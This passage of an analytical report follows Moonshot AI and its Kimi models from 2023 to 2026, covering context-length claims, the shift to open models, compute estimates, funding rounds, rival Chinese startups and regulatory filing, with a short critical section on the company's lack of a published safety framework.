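Yang called the technology "lossless" long context. In computing, lossless compression means the original can be recovered exactly. Yang used the term more loosely, to mean that Kimi could find specific details in a long document and reason about them. He said Kimi did this better than OpenAI's models in many cases, but he offered no test results and considered users the best benchmark. The 200,000-character limit doesn't show that he was right, since a model can accept a long text and still miss much of it. Yang himself said that length and accuracy had to improve together.

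In March 2024 Moonshot raised the limit to 2 million characters. So many people tried Kimi that it went down for two days, and the company apologised. Yang had said a few weeks earlier that context length would probably grow exponentially, with its own version of Moore's Law, the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moonshot's own models have not followed that pattern:

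| Release | Date | Stated context |
|---|---|---|
| First Kimi | October 2023 | 200,000 Chinese characters |
| Kimi upgrade | March 2024 | 2 million Chinese characters |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 128,000 tokens |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 million tokens |

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) both report the K3 figure. If each token is counted as one character, K2 accepted less text than the first Kimi, and K3 accepts half as much as the March 2024 version. The comparison is rough, because a token can cover more than one character and the early figures describe a consumer service rather than a downloadable model. Still, Moonshot evidently stopped treating maximum input length as its top priority.

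### The change of strategy in 2025

Moonshot narrowed its consumer plan first. Yang said in November 2024 that the company had tried several products at once, but that in February or March of that year he decided to concentrate on Kimi. He wanted to keep the team small, and thought doing fewer things was the best way. Shao reports that late in 2024 Yang also cut back some of the consumer business and moved resources back to developing models.

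In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, drew worldwide attention with a cheaply trained open model, one that anyone can download and adapt. Moonshot, which had kept Kimi's models closed until then, began to release them openly, most prominently K2 in July 2025, which The Wire China describes as strong in coding and in tasks it carries out on its own. The chatbot remained free, and Moonshot charged developers for using its models in their own software.

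Moonshot's decision in 2025 to release open models reversed what Yang had told Zhang in February 2024. Yang had said that open models were behind closed ones and would probably stay there, and that it would be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away, though companies that had fallen behind might do so. By that reasoning, the decision suggested that Moonshot was no longer leading. Another explanation is that DeepSeek had shown how much attention and developer interest an open model could attract. Both explanations are probably true. By 2026, Moonshot AI had made "We embrace open source" part of the mission statement on its GitHub page.

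The company's account of computing power changed too. In early 2024 Yang did not expect a shortage of AI chips to be a major problem for the next year or two. He told Overseas Unicorn he was confident of reaching a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations within a year. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Zhang Yutong, by then Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

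K2 shows how far Moonshot was from Yang's target. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations in a training run as six times the number of parameters in use, times the number of training tokens. K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is about 3% of 10<sup>26</sup>, nearly a year and a half after the interview. The estimate leaves out experiments and later stages of training, but these are unlikely to account for a thirtyfold difference. K2 was still one of the strongest open models of its time, so Zhang Yutong's emphasis on efficiency is more than an excuse.

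### What the founders said about safety

Moonshot's founding statements contain no commitment to safety, and its mission statement does not mention the subject. In the two long interviews of February 2024, Yang discussed safety only briefly, when Zhang raised it.

Zhang asked what he would do to protect humanity if he ended up running the world's leading AI company. Yang said it was too early to think about this, but that Moonshot was willing to cooperate with others in society and to put more safety measures in its models. He did not say what the measures would be or when they would apply. Asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has repeatedly warned about the technology, he said only that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in AI's future progress. Yang did not discuss how people would keep control of AI models, a noticeable gap given that he hoped for models that could improve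 themselves past human limits.

He treated interpretability, the effort to understand how a model arrives at its answers, as a matter of trust. He thought that if a model almost never hallucinated, or made things up, users would not need an explanation because its answers would be right. He expected scaling to fix hallucination, though perhaps in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour rather than in the initial training on text. He called that later stage alignment, and talked about it mainly as a question of finding the right data and making it cheaper.

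This argument has two problems. People need a way to check a model before they can know it is reliable, and explanations are one way. A model can also give accurate answers and still act in ways its users don't want, especially when it carries out tasks on its own. The second problem is more pressing for Moonshot's recent models than it was in early 2024, when Kimi mostly read documents and answered questions.

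Yang did raise one larger danger in the podcast with Cao Xi. In Shao's paraphrase, he worried that a few people could end up controlling AI, and he thought open and personalised models would help prevent this. The concern may well be sincere, but it is hard to reconcile with his defence of closed models in February 2024, and Moonshot acted on it only after DeepSeek's success.

Outside researchers still had not found a safety policy from Moonshot in 2025. In the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, the entry *Kimi OK Computer* covers one of Moonshot's agents and lists "None found" under "AI safety/trust framework". Moonshot may have internal rules that it has not published, but outsiders cannot hold it to those.

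## Moonshot's place among Chinese startups after ChatGPT

When Yang began raising money in February 2023, two Chinese startups, Zhipu (founded in 2019) and MiniMax (founded in late 2021), were already building large language models. More followed within months of Moonshot. Large technology companies were also developing models. Baidu, the search company, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, before Moonshot registered its Beijing company.

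### The competitors

| Company | Founder | Start | Early backing | First direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie and Tsinghua colleagues | 2019 | Tsinghua spin-off, then venture funds | Models for businesses |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | Late 2021 | Venture funds and the games company miHoYo | Chat with invented characters |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin and others | March 2023 | HongShan, ZhenFund | Consumer assistant with long context |
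| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, former head of Google China | Announced March 2023 | Lee's fund, Sinovation Ventures | Open models |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search company Sogou | April 2023 | Wang and his associates | Open models |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | April 2023 | Little disclosed before 2024 | Very large models for text and images |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | July 2023 | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Open models, at first for coding |

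Zhipu grew out of the university group where Yang had studied. In August 2022 it released GLM-130B, an open model with 130 billion parameters that handled both Chinese and English. That October, MiniMax launched Glow, an app for talking to fictional characters. Both companies therefore had a working model before ChatGPT came out, while Yang was still at Recurrent AI.

Moonshot had almost no head start over the other newcomers. Baichuan and StepFun were both founded in April 2023, the month Moonshot registered. The other newcomers' founders were also better known. Wang had built one of China's main search engines, Lee was a famous investor and author, and Jiang had been a vice-president at Microsoft.

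Yang's reputation was among researchers, but this seems to have been enough to attract investors. According to 硅星人Pro (2024), a Chinese technology publication, many venture capital firms tried to reach him early on, and he was careful about which ones he accepted. It also reports that three of Moonshot's co-founders each had more than 10,000 citations. DeepSeek did not compete for venture capital because Liang funded it through High-Flyer, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026).

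Long context gave Moonshot a brief technical lead. When Kimi appeared in October 2023, it could take in up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once, the most of any model on the market, according to 硅星人Pro. The best-known alternative, a version of Anthropic's Claude, took about 80,000. By February 2024, Baichuan and 01.AI were approaching 200,000 tokens.

### The first two funding rounds

Press reports usually say that Moonshot raised $60 million in its first round at a $300 million valuation and had about 40 employees. The amount and headcount fit Yang's account of a small team and a first round of under $100 million. 硅星人Pro reports $50 million, which is close enough to refer to the same round.

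金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It reports that HongShan (the name Sequoia China adopted in 2023), ZhenFund and others invested more than $200 million within two months of the company's registration, at a post-money valuation of $300 million. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that investors owned two thirds of a new company and that Yang's own account of the first round was wrong. The report probably combines the money from both 2023 rounds with the valuation from the first.

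The total also suggests a second round in 2023. By February 2024, Moonshot had reportedly raised about 9 billion yuan, or $1.25 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, including about $1 billion that month. That leaves about $250 million for 2023. Subtracting the first $60 million leaves about $190 million for a possible second round.

硅星人Pro describes a round of nearly $300 million in October 2023, led by HongShan. Moonshot had raised about 9.8 billion yuan by February if that was a single round, or about 9.4 billion if it was everything the company had raised in 2023. The second round was therefore between $190 million and $300 million, and probably in the lower half of that range, because the lower total is closer to the reported figure.

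### Alibaba and the February 2024 round

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, led Moonshot's February 2024 funding round, which raised over $1 billion and valued Moonshot at about $2.5 billion. Meituan, a delivery company, and Xiaohongshu, a social network, also joined, and HongShan invested again. 硅星人Pro called the round the largest single one for a Chinese model startup since ChatGPT, and noted that Yang had not previously taken money from internet companies.

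Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* states that the company invested a total of about $0.8 billion in Moonshot during the year ended March 2024, for a stake of about 36%. Alibaba bought preferred stock, whose holders normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closed.

At a valuation of $2.5 billion, however, $0.8 billion buys only 32%. Alibaba may have bought some of its shares at a lower price, for example from an existing shareholder, or its percentage may leave out shares reserved for employees. If these made up about 11% of the company, a normal proportion for a startup, 32% of all shares would be 36% of the rest. Rounding could also explain part of the gap.

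Alibaba supplied most of the money in the round and became a very large minority shareholder. By 硅星人Pro's count, it had also invested in Zhipu, Baichuan and 01.AI, while Tencent had backed Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax. Alibaba was also developing its own models, so it competed with the startups it funded.

Moonshot's later rounds, as 金融界 lists them, show how unevenly its valuation rose:

| Date | Amount raised | Reported valuation | Investors named |
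|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $50–60 million | $300 million | HongShan, ZhenFund |
| By October 2023 | $190–300 million | Not reported | HongShan |
| February 2024 | Over $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba, HongShan, Meituan, Xiaohongshu |
| May 2024 | Not reported | $3 billion | Tencent, Gaorong |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Not reported |
| February 2026 | Over $700 million | $10 billion | Not reported |
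| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion | Meituan's investment arm, China Mobile |
| July 2026 | Over $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Not reported |

Moonshot's valuation less than doubled between February 2024 and the end of 2025, a period that included the arbitration and DeepSeek's rise. It then grew about eightfold in seven months. Investors in 2024 clearly did not foresee the current valuation, and the early rounds are better evidence of Yang's standing as a researcher than of the company's later success.

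### Headcount and valuation in early 2024

Moonshot was the smallest of the leading startups by staff and the most valuable. 硅星人Pro learned from inside the company that it had about 70 people at the end of 2023, and other accounts from early 2024 say about 80. The publication does not explain where it got the figures for the other companies, so they are rough:

| Company | Employees | Valuation | Valuation per employee |
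|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 70–80 | $2.5 billion | $31–36 million |
| Zhipu | Over 500 | Nearly $2 billion | Up to $4 million |
| MiniMax | About 200 | Over $1.2 billion | About $6 million |
| Baichuan | Over 200 | Over $1 billion | About $5 million |

The last column exaggerates Moonshot's advantage because $1 billion of its valuation was cash it had just received. Without that money, its valuation is about $20 million per employee, still more than three times MiniMax's. Part of the remaining difference comes from Moonshot's choice to stay small and from the kind of business each company ran. Zhipu sold to companies and needed staff to install and adapt its models for them, while Moonshot had one consumer product and, as 硅星人Pro notes, did not need a large delivery team.

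Zhipu raised 2.5 billion yuan, or about $350 million, in 2023, and Baichuan had raised a similar amount by early 2024. Moonshot's total for 2023 was probably lower than either. The February 2024 round gave Moonshot the highest valuation in the group, but in March Alibaba led a $600 million round in MiniMax that reportedly valued it at about $2.5 billion, roughly the same as Moonshot.

### Clearance for public release

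China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities before offering the service to the public. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) describes the requirement as one of several safeguards meant to control content while letting Chinese companies compete.

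Three of Moonshot's rivals got through this process before it did:

- Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax were in the first batch, which became public on 31 August 2023.
- Moonshot's filing is dated 3 November 2023, according to Moonshot's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026).
- 01.AI was in the third batch, in January 2024.

TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) lists Moonshot with ten other products in the second batch of registered models, and dates the registration one day later than the company does. The second batch came about nine weeks after the first. Of the startups in the first batch, Zhipu and MiniMax had the advantage of being older than Moonshot, but Baichuan was just as new. Baichuan released its first open models in June 2023, whereas Moonshot had nothing for the public to use until October.

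Kimi appeared a few weeks before the filing date. This did not necessarily break the rules, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so companies could test a chatbot with a limited group first. Baidu had kept Ernie Bot behind a waiting list from March until its approval in August. The clearance date probably determined when Moonshot could open Kimi to everyone, but it had little effect on the company's position. Four months later, investors valued Moonshot above the three startups that had been ahead of it.

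### The "tigers" label

During 2024, Chinese media and investors began calling Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun the "six little tigers" of large models (大模型六小虎). It is unclear who coined the phrase, but the English-language press was writing about "AI tigers" by October 2024. Before these companies were founded, Chinese media had already called four computer-vision companies, including Zhou Xinyu's former employer Megvii, the "four little dragons" of AI.

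The group's membership was still unsettled in early 2024. In February, 硅星人Pro counted five Chinese model startups worth more than $1 billion and did not include StepFun, which had not yet shown its models to the public. DeepSeek was never on the list. It had no outside investors at the time, so it had no valuation to compare with theirs. It later affected Moonshot's strategy more than any of the six did.

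The label therefore doesn't describe the startups of March 2023 well, because journalists chose the six after they had raised a lot of money. Two of the six did not exist that month. The label also omits companies that dropped out. Perhaps the most prominent new AI model startup in early 2023 was Light Years Beyond, which the Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen announced in February with $50 million of his own money. Wang fell ill, and Meituan agreed to buy the company in June. By October 2023, China had 254 companies and research institutions with models of more than a billion parameters, 122 of them in Beijing, according to a city white paper that TMTPost cites. An investor in March 2023 could not have known which companies would succeed, and Moonshot had no product to judge.

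### The group in late 2026

Moonshot is now valued more highly than Zhipu and MiniMax, the two companies that started before it. In October 2026 Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reported a valuation of $50 billion, and 金融界 relays a Bloomberg report that the company hopes to raise up to $5 billion from the listing. Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reports that it has also considered listing in Shanghai. Zhipu and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their shares soared and then collapsed. 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026) reported that they stood at HK$350.4 and HK$111.2 on 27 November, even after gains of nearly 20% that day. If the number of shares has not changed since early October, Zhipu is worth about $22 billion and MiniMax about $5 billion, each down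 almost 90% from its peak. Each has lost roughly 45% of its value since 8 October. Private investors agreed Moonshot's $50 billion valuation before that fall, so public investors may not accept it. DeepSeek is probably worth more than any of the six. In August it was negotiating at a valuation of $74 billion before new investment, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that it eventually raised nearly twice its original target. Among the others, StepFun raised almost $2.5 billion in May, Lee plans to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027, and Wang has said Baichuan may start preparing for a listing that year.
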